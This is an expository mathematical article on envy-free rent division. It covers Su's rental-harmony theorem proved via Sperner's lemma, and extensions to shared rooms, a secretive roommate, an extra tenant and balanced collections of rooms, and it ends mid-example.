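# Envy-free rent division with shared rooms, a secretive agent, an extra agent and several houses

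## What does Su's rental-harmony theorem say, and why is it true?

Rent division is a problem in fair division, the field of mathematics and economics that deals with sharing goods or burdens among people who value them differently. Several people with different tastes rent a house together for a fixed rent, and the rooms are not all alike. They have to divide the rent among the rooms and, at the same time, decide who gets which room. The outcome is envy-free if nobody would rather have another room at that room's price.

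Economists had a solution by 1991, when Ahmet Alkan, Gabrielle Demange and David Gale treated the problem as one of constrained optimisation. Su (1999), in *Rental Harmony*, gave a more elementary proof. A friend moving into a house with several others had asked him whether the rent could always be split so that each person would prefer a different room. Su proved that such a split exists under mild assumptions. He built on the work of Forest Simmons, a graduate student who had used a lemma about labelled triangles to divide cakes. Simmons had shown his method to maths clubs and high school groups but never submitted it for publication.

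### The setting and the three assumptions

There are n agents and n rooms, and we scale the total rent to 1. A price vector p = (p₁, …, pₙ) lists the room prices, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. At each price vector p, agent i has a set Lᵢ(p) of preferred rooms, which he likes at least as much as any other room at those prices. The set can contain several rooms if there are ties. It does not depend on what the other agents choose.

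Su's theorem needs three assumptions about these sets.

1. Some room is always acceptable: Lᵢ(p) is never empty.
2. Agents are miserly: whenever at least one room is free, each agent prefers a free room to any room that costs something.
3. Preferences are closed: if an agent prefers a room at every price vector of a convergent sequence, he also prefers it at the limit.

Under these assumptions there is a price vector, and an assignment of one room to each agent, such that every agent gets one of his preferred rooms.

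The first assumption excludes houses so bad or so expensive that someone would refuse every room. The third is a continuity condition: an agent who wants a room at every price below 400 dollars must still want it at exactly 400, though it may then be tied with another room. The second is the demanding one. Quasilinear agents, who put a money value on each room and prefer the room with the largest value minus price, can easily violate it.

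An agent only has to pick a room when shown a complete list of prices, and his pick may depend on the whole list. He never has to name a sum of money. Azrieli and Shmaya (2018), in *Rental Harmony with Roommates*, give several reasons for wanting this generality. One concerns a buyer who plans ahead and can choose a high, intermediate or low type of car. If the high type is very expensive, he buys the intermediate one and keeps it for years. If the price of the high type falls, he may buy the low one now, save, and upgrade later. He has switched from intermediate to low although neither of their prices changed. Such a person cannot say whether he prefers room 1 at 400 to room 2 at 300 until he knows what the other rooms cost.

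The second and third assumptions together have a consequence that the proof below relies on: if several rooms are free, every agent prefers all of them. Azrieli and Shmaya prove it with an explicit sequence, and they need only that each agent likes at least one of the free rooms. Take a price vector p with two or more free rooms, and let r be one of them. For a small number t > 0, keep room r free and change the price of every other room s to

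(1 − t)·pₛ + t/(n − 1).

These prices still add up to 1, and r is now the only free room, so every miserly agent prefers r. As t shrinks to 0, the prices converge to p, and because preferences are closed, every agent also prefers r at p. The same argument applies to each of the other free rooms. With three rooms and prices (0, 0, 1), for instance, the vectors (0, t, 1 − t) show that everyone prefers room 1, and (t, 0, 1 − t) show that everyone also prefers room 2.

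### The price simplex and Sperner's lemma

The set of all price vectors is a line segment for two rooms, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four, and an (n − 1)-dimensional simplex for n rooms, called the price simplex. At each corner of the triangle, one room's price is the whole rent and the other two rooms are free. Along each side, excluding the endpoints, exactly one room is free. Inside the triangle, every room has a positive price.

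A triangulation cuts the simplex into small simplices, called cells, so that any two cells meet in a common face or not at all. Suppose each vertex of the triangulation is labelled with a number from 1 to n. A cell is fully labelled if its n vertices have n different labels. The labels form a Sperner labelling if each vertex is labelled with the index of one of its non-zero coordinates. In a Sperner labelling of a triangle, for example, the corner (1, 0, 0) must have label 1, a vertex on the side between corners 1 and 2 must have label 1 or 2, and an interior vertex may have any label.

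Sperner's lemma, published in 1928, states that every Sperner labelling has an odd number of fully labelled cells, and therefore at least one. For a triangle, the proof follows paths from cell to cell through "doors", which are edges whose endpoints have a chosen pair of different labels.

An edge of a small triangle is a door if its ends have the labels 1 and 2. On the outer boundary, doors can occur only on the side between corner 1 and corner 2, because each of the other sides lacks one of those two labels. Along that side, the label starts as 1 at corner 1 and ends as 2 at corner 2, so it switches an odd number of times. Every switch is a door, so the number of outer doors is odd.

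A small triangle labelled 1, 2, 3 has exactly one door. A triangle labelled 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two doors, and any other has none.

A walk starts by entering through an outer door. If the triangle behind the door is fully labelled, the walk stops there. Otherwise the triangle has one other door, and the walk continues through it. No triangle can come up twice, since it would need a third door, and there are finitely many triangles, so the walk ends either in a fully labelled triangle or back outside through another outer door. Each walk that leads back outside uses two outer doors. Since the number of outer doors is odd, an odd number of them lead to fully labelled triangles. Walks from the boundary may miss some fully labelled triangles, but walks of the same kind join these in pairs, so the total is still odd.

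For more rooms, the proof is by induction. A door is then a facet of a cell (a face of one dimension less) whose vertices have the labels 1 to n − 1. All outer doors lie on the facet of the price simplex where pₙ = 0. The labels there form a Sperner labelling with n − 1 labels, so the number of outer doors is odd by the lemma for one dimension less. The rest of the walk argument is the same. Su traces this constructive argument to D. I. A. Cohen and Harold Kuhn in the 1960s.

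### Labels on free rooms

In Simmons's cake problem, the coordinates are the sizes of the pieces. A hungry person never picks an empty piece, so no vertex is labelled with a zero coordinate, and the answers form a Sperner labelling. In rent division, however, the coordinates are the prices of the rooms, and a miserly agent chooses a free room when there is one. If we label each vertex with a room that some agent prefers at those prices, a vertex on the side where only room 1 is free gets the label 1, the one label that Sperner's rule forbids there.

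The answers obey a different rule, Scarf's boundary condition, which gives each boundary vertex the index of one of its zero coordinates. The economist Herbert Scarf used such labellings to compute equilibrium prices, and Su credits the corresponding lemma to his *The Computation of Equilibrium Prices* (1977). Scarf's condition alone does not guarantee a fully labelled cell. For example, if the triangle is left uncut, its corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) can be labelled 2, 1 and 1. Each label is the number of a room that is free at that corner, but the only cell is the whole triangle, and no corner is labelled 3.

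There are two ways out: a triangulation that is fine enough, or more care in choosing among free rooms.

Freund (1984), in *Combinatorial Theorems on the Simplotope That Generalize Results on the Simplex*, makes "fine enough" precise. If no cell has vertices on all n facets of the simplex, every Scarf labelling has a fully labelled cell, however ties are broken. The undivided triangle fails this condition because it has vertices on all three sides. Freund's proof starts from the fact that in any labelling, even one with no boundary rule, some cell or face of a cell has as its labels exactly the coordinates that are positive somewhere on it. If these are all n coordinates, it is a fully labelled cell. Otherwise, some coordinate is zero on the whole face, so the face lies in the boundary, where a vertex labelled k has pₖ = 0. Each coordinate among the labels is therefore zero at some vertex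 of the face, and every other coordinate is zero on the whole face. The face then has vertices on all n facets, which the condition rules out.

Su's triangulation passes the test. He used barycentric subdivision, which marks the centre of every face of every cell and joins these centres into smaller cells. After one round, each cell contains one corner of the price simplex, and its other vertices are centres of faces that contain this corner. The room that carries the whole rent at that corner has a positive price throughout the cell, so the cell misses the facet where that room is free. Later rounds only cut these cells into smaller ones, which miss the same facet.

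*Achieving Rental Harmony with a Secretive Roommate* (Frick, Houston-Edwards and Meunier, 2019) gives the other method, which is shorter and works for any triangulation. We arrange the rooms in the circular order 1, 2, …, n, and then 1 again. At a boundary vertex some rooms are free and some are not, so somewhere around the circle a free room i + 1 comes directly after a room i that is not free. We choose such a room i + 1 as the label. Every agent prefers all the free rooms, so this label is still a truthful answer.

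Now lower all the labels in the triangulation by one, with 1 turning into n. A boundary vertex that had the label i + 1 now has the label i, and room i has a positive price there. That is Sperner's rule. Interior vertices cannot break it, since all their coordinates are positive. For three rooms the whole boundary looks like this:

| Where the vertex lies | Free rooms | Label chosen | Label after the shift |
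|---|---|---|---|
| Corner (1, 0, 0) | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Corner (0, 1, 0) | 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Corner (0, 0, 1) | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Side where only room 1 is free | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Side where only room 2 is free | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Side where only room 3 is free | 3 | 3 | 2 |

By Sperner's lemma, some cell has all n shifted labels. The shift only renames labels, one for one, so the same cell had all n original labels. In the undivided triangle, the rule replaces the bad labels 2, 1, 1 with 2, 3, 1, which fixes the problem.

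*Existence of Balanced Simplices on Polytopes* (van der Laan, Talman and Yang, 2000) states Scarf's lemma with nearly the same rule, but in the opposite direction round the circle. The label of a boundary vertex is the first room i that is free while room i + 1 is not. This version also needs no condition on the triangulation. Su instead let the agents break ties as they liked and passed to a dual simplex, where the labels obey Sperner's rule. The old corners become facets of the dual simplex, and the centres of the old facets become its corners.

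The name "Scarf's lemma" more often refers to a different result, from Scarf's 1967 work on the core of a game, the set of outcomes that no coalition of players can improve on by acting alone. That lemma concerns two matrices of the same size, with m rows. Under certain conditions, one can choose the same m columns in both matrices so that a given vector is a combination of the chosen columns of the first matrix with non-negative weights, and the chosen columns of the second dominate. Dominating means that for every column of the second matrix there is a row in which that column's entry is no larger than any of the entries in the chosen columns. Unlike the labelling lemma, the 1967 lemma involves no simplex of prices and no rule about zero coordinates. The two do share a style of proof. In their survey *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg*,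 De Loera, Goaoc and colleagues (2018) find the parity argument behind Sperner's lemma in Scarf's proof of what they call his "classical lemma in game theory". Everything about rent below uses the labelling lemma.

### The proof of the theorem

The remaining step is to combine the n agents into a single labelling. Su does this with Simmons's method, which assigns every vertex to one agent, its owner.

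1. Cut the price simplex by repeated barycentric subdivision until the cells are small. Each cell of the last round has n vertices, and these are the centres of faces of dimension 0, 1, …, n − 1 of a cell from the round before (a vertex counts as its own centre). Let agent 1 own all the centres of 0-dimensional faces, agent 2 those of 1-dimensional faces, and so on. Every cell then has exactly one vertex for each agent.

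2. Each vertex is a price vector. Ask its owner which room he would choose at those prices, and write down the number of the room. By the first assumption he has an answer. If he is torn between several rooms at an interior vertex, any of them will do. At a boundary vertex use the cyclic rule, which picks a room that he is sure to prefer.

3. By the relabelling argument, some cell is fully labelled. Its n vertices belong to n different agents, and the labels are n different rooms. So the cell pairs every agent with a room of his own, and each agent prefers his room at the prices of his own vertex.

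4. The agents answered at slightly different prices. To remove the differences, repeat the first three steps with finer and finer triangulations. This gives an infinite sequence of fully labelled cells, each with its pairing of agents and rooms. Only n! pairings exist, so at least one of them occurs infinitely often. Keep only the cells with that pairing. The price simplex is closed and bounded, so some of these cells converge to a single price vector p\*. Since their size shrinks to zero, all their vertices converge to p\*.

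5. Take any agent and the room that the pairing gives him. Along the sequence, the price vectors at his vertices converge to p\*, and he prefers that room at every one of them. Preferences are closed, so he prefers it at p\* too. This holds for all agents at once, and no two of them have the same room. The prices p\* and the pairing are envy-free.

Housemates who do not care about a difference of a cent can stop at the third step, with cells less than a cent wide, because the limit is needed only to make the result exact.

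In the special case where all n agents have the same preferences, the theorem gives envy-free prices at which one agent prefers room 1, another prefers room 2, and so on. Since the agents are alike, each is indifferent among all the rooms at these prices. So for any person whose preferences meet the three assumptions, there are prices at which he would accept any room in the house.

### A two-room example

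Frick and colleagues open with Larry, who has rented a two-room apartment for 1,000 dollars and thinks that 600 for room 1 and 400 for room 2 is a fair split. We take this to mean that Larry prefers room 1 when it costs 600 or less, and room 2 when room 1 costs 600 or more. Suppose that his new roommate Moe likes room 1 a little more than Larry does and switches to room 2 when room 1 costs 700. Suppose also that both take a free room if there is one. Then, at any price of room 1 between 600 and 700, Moe takes room 1, Larry takes room 2, and neither envies the other.

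The proof reaches the same result less directly. The price simplex is now the segment of prices for room 1 from 0 to 1,000. Halving the segment, then halving each half, gives the vertices 0, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. The new midpoints, 250 and 750, belong to Moe, and the other three vertices belong to Larry. The owners choose room 1 at the first three vertices and room 2 at the last two. The only fully labelled cell therefore runs from 500 to 750, since Larry chooses room 1 when it costs 500 and Moe chooses room 2 when room 1 costs 750.

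That pairing is the wrong one. Larry accepts room 1 only up to 600, and Moe accepts room 2 only from 700, so no single price suits both. Nothing has gone wrong in the lemma. The cell is 250 dollars wide, and the two men answered at prices that far apart. Further cuts repair it:

| Width of a cell | Fully labelled cell (the leftmost, if there are several) | Larry's choice | Moe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
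| 250 | 500 to 750 | room 1 | room 2 |
| 125 | 625 to 750 | room 2 | room 1 |
| 62.50 | 562.50 to 625 | room 2 | room 1 |
| 31.25 | 593.75 to 625 | room 2 | room 1 |

The pairing stays the same from the second row on, which is why the fourth step of the proof keeps only the cells with one recurring pairing before taking a limit. The last two rows each have three fully labelled cells, an odd number, as Sperner's lemma requires. The leftmost cells converge to a price of 600. At that price Larry is indifferent and Moe prefers room 1, so Moe takes room 1 and Larry takes room 2.

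The limit is the split Larry had in mind from the start. He could have announced it without knowing anything about Moe, because at 600 and 400 he is content with whichever room Moe leaves him. This is obvious with two agents, but it is much less obvious whether it carries over to larger houses.

### Hall's marriage theorem

In Su's proof, each agent answers once per cell, and a fully labelled cell already gives an assignment of rooms. The generalisations collect more than one answer from each agent, or let several agents answer at the same vertex. This gives a list of acceptable rooms for each agent, which we still have to turn into an assignment. By Hall's marriage theorem, each agent can get a different room from their own list exactly when, for every group of k agents, the group's lists together contain at least k different rooms.

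This requirement is Hall's condition. It is necessary because if two agents both accept only room 1, one of them will be unhappy. We can prove that it is also sufficient by a short induction on the number of agents. We assume Hall's condition and consider the groups that do not include every agent.

Suppose first that every such group of k agents likes at least k + 1 rooms. Then give any one agent any room on his list and remove both. Each group of remaining agents loses at most one room it likes, so Hall's condition still holds, and by induction the remaining agents can be matched to different rooms they like.

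Otherwise some group of k agents, but not all the agents, likes exactly k rooms in total. By induction, we can assign each of these agents a different room they like. We then remove these agents and their rooms. Hall's condition still holds for the agents and rooms that remain. If m of the remaining agents liked fewer than m of the remaining rooms, then they and the first group would together be k + m agents who like fewer than k + m rooms, which contradicts Hall's condition for the original lists.

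The stronger condition in the first case, that every group has one room to spare, is what n − 1 agents need if someone else is to take any room he likes.

Four extensions of Su's theorem build on this material. Azrieli and Shmaya let rooms have capacities, so that several agents can share a room. Frick and colleagues set the prices using only the preferences of n − 1 agents. The last agent, called the secretive agent, doesn't reveal his preferences and picks a room first. In the third extension, there are n + 1 agents for n rooms, and the prices must suit the remaining n agents no matter who leaves. In the fourth, every agent needs a room in each of several houses.

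## How can one price vector be tested against every agent's choices at once?

In Su's proof, one agent names a preferred room at each vertex, so a fully labelled cell shows only one preferred room per agent. That is not enough if somebody else may take a room first. Every group of k agents then needs at least k + 1 preferred rooms between them, but k agents who each name one room can name at most k.

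We ask every agent to choose a room at every vertex, so m agents give m labellings of the triangulation. All the agents follow the same cyclic rule when several rooms are free, so one renaming of the rooms turns all m labellings into Sperner labellings. We use the renamed labels from here on. The renaming doesn't change counts or assignments of rooms.

Sperner's lemma now gives each agent a fully labelled cell, but these cells can be far apart. In the two-room example with cells 62.50 dollars wide, Larry's only fully labelled cell runs from 562.50 to 625, and Moe's runs from 687.50 to 750. We need a single cell in which all the agents' answers together include enough rooms.

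### From labels to maps

Frick and colleagues turn each agent i's labelling into a map λᵢ from the price simplex, with corners e₁, …, eₙ, to itself. The map sends every vertex labelled j to eⱼ and is linear on each cell, so it sends a weighted average of the cell's vertices to the same weighted average of their images. For example, it sends the centre of a small triangle labelled 1, 1, 2 to (2/3, 1/3, 0). The j-th coordinate of λᵢ(p) is the total weight, in p, of the vertices where agent i named room j. If it is positive, agent i named room j at one or more vertices of the cell containing p.

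Sperner's rule ensures that λᵢ maps every face into itself. For example, each vertex on the side between corners 1 and 2 has label 1 or 2, so λᵢ maps that whole side into itself. Everything below relies on the fact that if a continuous map from a polytope to itself maps every face into itself, then it is onto, meaning that every point of the polytope is the image of some point.

For a line segment, this is the intermediate value theorem. The general proof in De Loera, Peterson and Su (2002), *A Polytopal Generalization of Sperner's Lemma*, uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a polytope to itself sends some point to itself. Suppose f misses an interior point y. For each point x, draw the ray from f(x) through y, and let g(x) be the point where the ray leaves the polytope. This g is continuous, so some x₀ has g(x₀) = x₀. The point x₀ lies on the boundary,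 in some face F, and f(x₀) is also in F because f maps each face into itself. But y lies on the segment from f(x₀) to x₀, so y is in F too, which is impossible for an interior point. The same argument inside each face covers the boundary points.

Sperner's lemma follows because the map is onto. Some p maps to the centre (1/n, …, 1/n), whose coordinates are all positive, so the cell containing p has all n labels. Frick and colleagues also prove, without Brouwer's theorem, the onto property for piecewise-linear maps, using a walk from cell to cell much like the walk through doors.

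### Averaging the maps

The m maps go from the same simplex to the same simplex, so we can average them. Give agent i a positive weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let

λ(p) = α₁λ₁(p) + … + αₘλₘ(p).

Faces are convex, so λ also maps every face into itself and is therefore onto. Choose p with λ(p) = (1/n, …, 1/n), and form a table with a row for each agent and a column for each room. The entry for agent i and room j is αᵢ times the j-th coordinate of λᵢ(p). Row i sums to αᵢ, each column sums to 1/n, and the entry for agent i and room j is positive only if agent i named room j in the cell around p.

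With n agents and equal weights, the table gives another proof of Su's theorem. The rows of any k agents sum to k/n. This total lies entirely in the columns of the rooms these agents named, and each column sums to only 1/n, so together they named at least k rooms, which is Hall's condition.

Unequal weights determine whether Larry or Moe gets a choice of rooms. As the price of room 1 rises, Larry's share of "room 2" answers climbs from 0 at 562.50 to 1 at 625, and Moe's climbs from 0 at 687.50 to 1 at 750. With weights of 1/2 each, the average share is 1/2 everywhere from 625 to 687.50, where Larry names room 2 and Moe names room 1. If Larry has weight 3/4 and Moe 1/4, the weighted average passes 1/2 at about 604, inside Larry's own fully labelled cell, where he names both rooms. With the weights reversed, it passes 1/2 at about 708, where Moe names both.

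### The KKM theorem and Gale's colourful version

Gale used averaging before the theorem on rent was proved. His *Equilibrium in a Discrete Exchange Economy with Money* (1984) applies it to a market in which each of n traders owns some money and an indivisible object, such as a house, and wants at most one object. Gale proved that there are prices at which each trader demands a different object. He allowed unusual preferences. A trader's choice between two objects may depend on the price of a third, and an ill-informed trader may want an object more when it costs more, taking the price as a sign of quality.

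Gale worked with sets of prices instead of labels. He started from the KKM theorem, which Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz published in 1929. It concerns closed sets C₁, …, Cₙ in the simplex, one for each corner. If, for every face (including the whole simplex), the sets belonging to its corners together cover it, then all n sets have a point in common.

This is Sperner's lemma in terms of coverings. The theorem follows from the lemma if each vertex of a triangulation is labelled with the number of a set that contains it, using only corners of the smallest face on which the vertex lies. This is a Sperner labelling, and as the triangulation gets finer, fully labelled cells converge to a point that belongs to every set. Conversely, given a Sperner labelling and its map λ, let Cⱼ be the set of points where the j-th coordinate of λ is at least 1/n. These sets satisfy the KKM condition. At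 a point common to all of them, every coordinate of λ equals 1/n, so the cell containing that point is fully labelled.

For rent, the natural j-th set consists of the prices at which an agent prefers room j. These sets satisfy a dual condition: the j-th set contains every price vector at which room j is free. Closed sets that cover the simplex and satisfy this condition also have a common point. *Using the KKM theorem*, a survey by McGinnis and Zerbib (2024), traces this dual theorem to Sperner. For a single agent, the common point is again a price vector at which any room suits him.

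In Gale's generalisation, the colourful KKM theorem, each of n people has their own KKM covering. Some point then lies in the first set of one person, the second set of another, and so on through all n people. Gale called this the "red, white and blue lemma". If three people each paint a triangle in these colours by the KKM rule, some point is red for one, white for another and blue for the third.

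He first proved it for open sets. For each person he chose continuous, non-negative functions that add up to 1, with the j-th function positive only inside that person's j-th set. These functions are the coordinates of a map that sends every face into itself, as λᵢ does, and the average of the n maps sends some point to the centre. Put the functions' values at that point in a table with a row for each person and a column for each set. Each row adds up to 1, and so does each column, because its average is 1/n. Such a table always has n positive entries with no two in the same row or column, which match each person with a different set. A limiting argument extends the proof to closed sets.

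Asada, Frick and colleagues (2017) say in *Fair division and generalizations of Sperner- and KKM-type results* that Su didn't know of Gale's lemma. They say Oleg Musin was apparently the first to notice that the lemma is equivalent to the existence of envy-free cake divisions. They also average the maps for rent without renaming any rooms. Since agents take free rooms, each map then sends a boundary face into the opposite face. On a triangle, when a point goes once round the boundary, so does its image, which is enough to make the map onto.

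In 1989, R. B. Bapat proved a version for labellings. Given n Sperner labellings, there are at least n! ways to choose a cell and order its vertices so that the first labelling at the first vertex, the second at the second, and so on, give n different labels. On Su's barycentric subdivision, the number is n! because there are n! ways to distribute the n kinds of vertex among the agents, and each distribution has a fully labelled cell.

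### A simplex of agents and a simplex of rooms

The averaging method gives the agents weights and the rooms a target. *Multilabeled versions of Sperner's and Fan's lemmas and applications* (Meunier and Su, 2018) treats agents and rooms alike. It takes the product of a second simplex, which has one corner uᵢ for each of the m agents, and the price simplex. A point of the product is a pair (a, b), where a = (a₁, …, aₘ) puts weights on the agents and b = (b₁, …, bₙ) puts weights on the rooms. For two agents, Larry and Moe, and three rooms, the product is a triangular prism with Larry's copy of the price triangle at the bottom and Moe's at the top.

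1. Triangulate the product using only the vertices (uᵢ, v), where v is a vertex of the price triangulation. Do it so that each simplex of the product lies over a single cell of prices.

2. Send (uᵢ, v) to the corner (uᵢ, eⱼ), where j is the room that agent i named at v, and extend the map linearly. It keeps every face of the product within itself, so it is onto.

3. Choose a target point (a, b). Find a simplex whose image contains the target, and take one with as few vertices as possible. Its vertices then go to different corners of the product.

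4. Draw a graph with the agents on one side and the rooms on the other. Join agent i to room j if (uᵢ, eⱼ) is one of these corners. The target is a weighted average of the corners, so give each edge the weight of its corner.

Comparing coordinates shows that the edges at agent i have total weight aᵢ and those at room j have total weight bⱼ. Every edge joins an agent to a room that the agent named at prices in the same small cell. The product has dimension m + n − 2, so the simplex has at most m + n − 1 vertices and the graph has at most that many edges.

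The limit argument is the same as in Su's proof, except that a graph recurs instead of a pairing. At the limiting price vector, each agent prefers every room that this graph connects him to.

None of these steps restricts (a, b). We can put the target anywhere in the product, and choosing the target chooses the theorem.

### The multilabelled Sperner lemma

Suppose that a triangulated simplex with n corners carries m Sperner labellings. Meunier and Su's lemma has two parts:

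1. For any positive integers k₁, …, kₘ that add up to m + n − 1, there is a cell on which labelling i uses at least kᵢ different labels, for every i.
2. For any positive integers h₁, …, hₙ that add up to m + n − 1, there is a cell on which at least hⱼ labellings use the label j, for every j.

With a single labelling, both parts reduce to Sperner's lemma.

To prove part 1, choose the target

aᵢ = (kᵢ − 1)/n + 1/(mn) and bⱼ = 1/n.

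The aᵢ add up to (n − 1)/n + 1/n = 1, as required. The edges at each room have total weight 1/n, so no edge can weigh more than 1/n. The edges at agent i have total weight greater than (kᵢ − 1)/n, so there must be at least kᵢ of them, and they lead to different rooms, which proves part 1. Every room also has an edge, since bⱼ is positive, so the agents together name all n rooms. The proof of part 2 is the same with agents and rooms exchanged.

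Take three rooms and two agents, again Larry and Moe. The counts add up to 4. If we want two rooms from each man, the target is a = (1/2, 1/2) and b = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). An edge carries at most 1/3, so neither man can make up his 1/2 with one edge. There are at most four edges, so each man has exactly two, and since they reach all three rooms, exactly one room is on both lists. For instance, the cell may look like this:

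| | First vertex | Second vertex | Third vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry names | room 1 | room 1 | room 3 |
| Moe names | room 2 | room 3 | room 2 |

Larry's map sends the centre of this cell to (2/3, 0, 1/3) and Moe's sends it to (0, 2/3, 1/3), so the average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The edges from Larry to room 1 and from Moe to room 2 each have weight 1/3, and both men's edges to room 3 have weight 1/6. Whichever room a third person takes, Larry and Moe can take one each of the other two.

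We can now apply part 2, requiring two agents at room 3 and one at each of the other rooms. The target becomes a = (1/2, 1/2) and b = (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Neither man can supply 2/3 alone, so both name room 3. The cell in the table also meets this target, but so would a cell in which Moe names all three rooms and Larry names only room 3. In that cell, Larry has named no other room he could take if somebody else takes room 3.

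Part 1 began as a conjecture in Frédéric Meunier's dissertation. Babson gave the first proof, by contradiction, in *Meunier Conjecture* (2012). If no cell met the counts, the labellings would produce a continuous map from the simplex to its boundary whose restriction to the boundary could be deformed into the identity, and no such map exists. Frick and colleagues then found an elementary proof that uses a weighted average of the maps, where agent i's weight is the aᵢ above. Larry's 3/4 and Moe's 1/4 were these weights for the counts 2 and 1. Meunier and Su added part 2 in its present form.

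The lemma lets us prescribe how many rooms each agent names, but not how their lists overlap. Babson gives an example with three labellings and four labels. In terms of cake, agent i wants piece i, or piece 4 if piece i is empty. If we ask for two pieces from each agent, all three name piece 4 in every solution. So we can't get a chain in which the first agent shares a piece with the second, and the second shares a different piece with the third.

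Babson left open whether some solution always has a connected graph, meaning that one can get from any room to any other by steps between rooms that the same agent named. The weights in the proof of part 1 show that the graph is always connected. If a connected component has r agents and s rooms, the total weight of its edges is s/n when counted at the rooms. Counted at the agents, it is a whole number divided by n, plus r/(mn). Hence r/m is a whole number, so the component contains all m agents. Every room has an edge to some agent, so the component also contains all the rooms.

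### Targets for the theorems on rent

The extensions of Su's theorem differ mainly in the target:

| Number of agents | Weight of agent i | Weight of room j | What the graph provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1/n | 1/n | A different room for each agent |
| m, with capacities cⱼ adding up to m | 1/m | cⱼ/m | cⱼ agents for room j |
| n − 1 | 1/(n − 1) | 1/n | An assignment whichever room the secretive agent takes |
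| n + 1 | 1/(n + 1) | 1/n | An assignment whichever agent leaves |

Meunier and Su point out that Gale's averaging would prove all of these too, but the product makes the symmetry between agents and rooms visible. Swapping the two simplices turns the target for the secretive-agent problem into the one for the extra-agent problem. *Lower bounds on the number of envy-free divisions* (Jojić, Panina and Živaljević, 2025) credits Meunier and Su with this unified view.

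## Do envy-free rents exist when several people share a room?

Three people rent a house with one double and one single room for 1,200 dollars a month. They would pay 100, 250 and 400 dollars more, respectively, for the single than for a place in the double. If each place in the double costs 300 dollars and the single costs 600, the payments add up to 1,200. The single then costs 300 dollars more than a place in the double, so the third person takes the single, the other two prefer the double, and nobody envies anyone else.

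Any difference from 250 to 400 would also work. If a place in the double costs d, the single costs 1,200 − 2d and the difference is 1,200 − 3d, so d can range from about 267 to 317.

Azrieli and Shmaya proved that such prices exist for every house with shared rooms, under the same three assumptions as in Su's theorem. Each room r has a capacity cᵣ, a positive whole number, and the capacities add up to the number of agents, n. The occupants of room r split its price pᵣ equally, so each pays pᵣ/cᵣ. The room prices again add up to 1, and agent i's preferred rooms Lᵢ(p) may depend on all of them. Then there is a price vector p\* for which the agents can be assigned to rooms, exactly cᵣ to each room r, so that every agent gets one of his preferred rooms at those prices. Su's theorem is the case in which every capacity is 1.

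The three tenants meet the assumptions. If the double is free, the single costs 1,200 and everyone chooses the double. If the single is free, a place in the double costs 600 and everyone chooses the single.

If a house has more places than people, we can invent tenants for the spare places, apply the theorem and then remove the invented tenants. The real tenants still envy nobody, but somebody has to cover the rent for the empty places.

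A room of capacity 7 can represent any good that comes in seven units. Azrieli and Shmaya do not consider efficiency because their agents compare rooms only at one price vector at a time. We cannot tell from such preferences whether an agent would be happier at different prices.

### Copies of a room

If agents are quasilinear, we can split the double into two places, treat each place as a room, and use a model with exactly one agent per room, such as the typical one in *Fair Rent Division* (2025). We have each agent value the two places equally. Envy-free prices for the two places must then be equal, because otherwise the agent in the more expensive place would envy the agent in the cheaper one. The price of the double is the sum of the two prices.

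The copies are a problem when preferences depend on the whole price vector. Azrieli and Shmaya describe an agent who first prefers room C. When room A becomes more expensive, he switches to room B, which is similar to A and now looks like a bargain. His preferences over rooms don't determine whether he would also switch if only one of two places in A became more expensive, because they are defined only for prices at which all places in a room cost the same. Azrieli and Shmaya conclude that preferences over rooms cannot be turned into preferences over places, so there is no straightforward reduction to Su's theorem.

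That conclusion is too pessimistic, because we can construct artificial preferences over places without knowing the agent's real ones. Given a price for every place, we add up the prices in each room and find the rooms the agent prefers at these totals. In the artificial preferences, he likes the cheapest places in those rooms and every free place in the house. So he always likes some place, he likes all the free ones, and his preferences over places are closed because his preferences over rooms are. The proof of Su's theorem needs only these three properties, so there are envy-free prices for the places, with a different agent in each.

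All places in a room cost the same. If two had different prices, nobody would like the more expensive one, because it is neither free nor the cheapest in its room, but every place goes to an agent who likes it. An agent who pays for his place therefore has one of his preferred rooms. An agent with a free place lives in a room where every place is free, and he prefers that room because he is miserly. So Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem follows from Su's.

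The drawback of cutting the rooms into places is that it adds dimensions to the price simplex. With 100 students and two types of room, the simplex goes from a line segment to 99 dimensions. The two proofs below work with the room prices directly.

### Enough demand for every set of rooms

For a set T of rooms, let c(T) be their total capacity. Suppose that for every T, at least c(T) agents like one or more of the rooms in T. Then we can fill every room to capacity with agents who like it. To prove this, we use Hall's theorem to find an agent for each place, rather than a room for each agent. Take any group of places, and let T be the set of rooms that contain them. The group has at most c(T) places, and at least c(T) agents like a room in T, so Hall's condition holds. Every place therefore gets a different agent who likes its room, and since there are n places and n agents, everyone gets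 a place.

We need a single price vector that passes this test for every T. Let K(T) be the set of price vectors at which at least c(T) agents like a room in T. In the example, at least two people want the double when the whole double costs 633 or less, and at least one wants the single when the whole double costs 533 or more (rounded to whole dollars). These two ranges, K({double}) and K({single}), overlap from 533 to 633. These are the envy-free prices found above, now given for both places in the double together.

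Each K(T) is closed because it is a finite union of closed sets. Each set in the union corresponds to a choice of c(T) agents and, for each of them, a room in T. It consists of the price vectors at which all these agents prefer the rooms chosen for them, and it is closed because preferences are closed.

### Balanced collections

A collection of sets of rooms is balanced if we can give the sets non-negative weights so that, for every room, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1. With three rooms, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are balanced because each room lies in two pairs and we can give each pair weight 1/2. The sets {1} and {2, 3} are also balanced, with weight 1 each. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} alone are not balanced, because rooms 2 and 3 each lie in only one pair, so both weights must be 1, which gives room 1 a total of 2.

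If a collection is balanced, its sets K(T) together cover the whole price simplex. To prove it, take any price vector and let each agent name one preferred room. Let d(T) be the number of agents who name a room in T, and w(T) the weight of T. For each room, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1, so the sum of w(T)·d(T) over the collection counts each agent once and equals n. The sum of w(T)·c(T) counts each place once and also equals n. Since the two sums are equal, at least one T with a positive weight has d(T) ≥ c(T), and the price vector lies in its K(T).

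For example, let four agents share three rooms with capacities 2, 1 and 1. At some price vector, two of them prefer only room 2 and the other two prefer only room 3, so nobody wants room 1.

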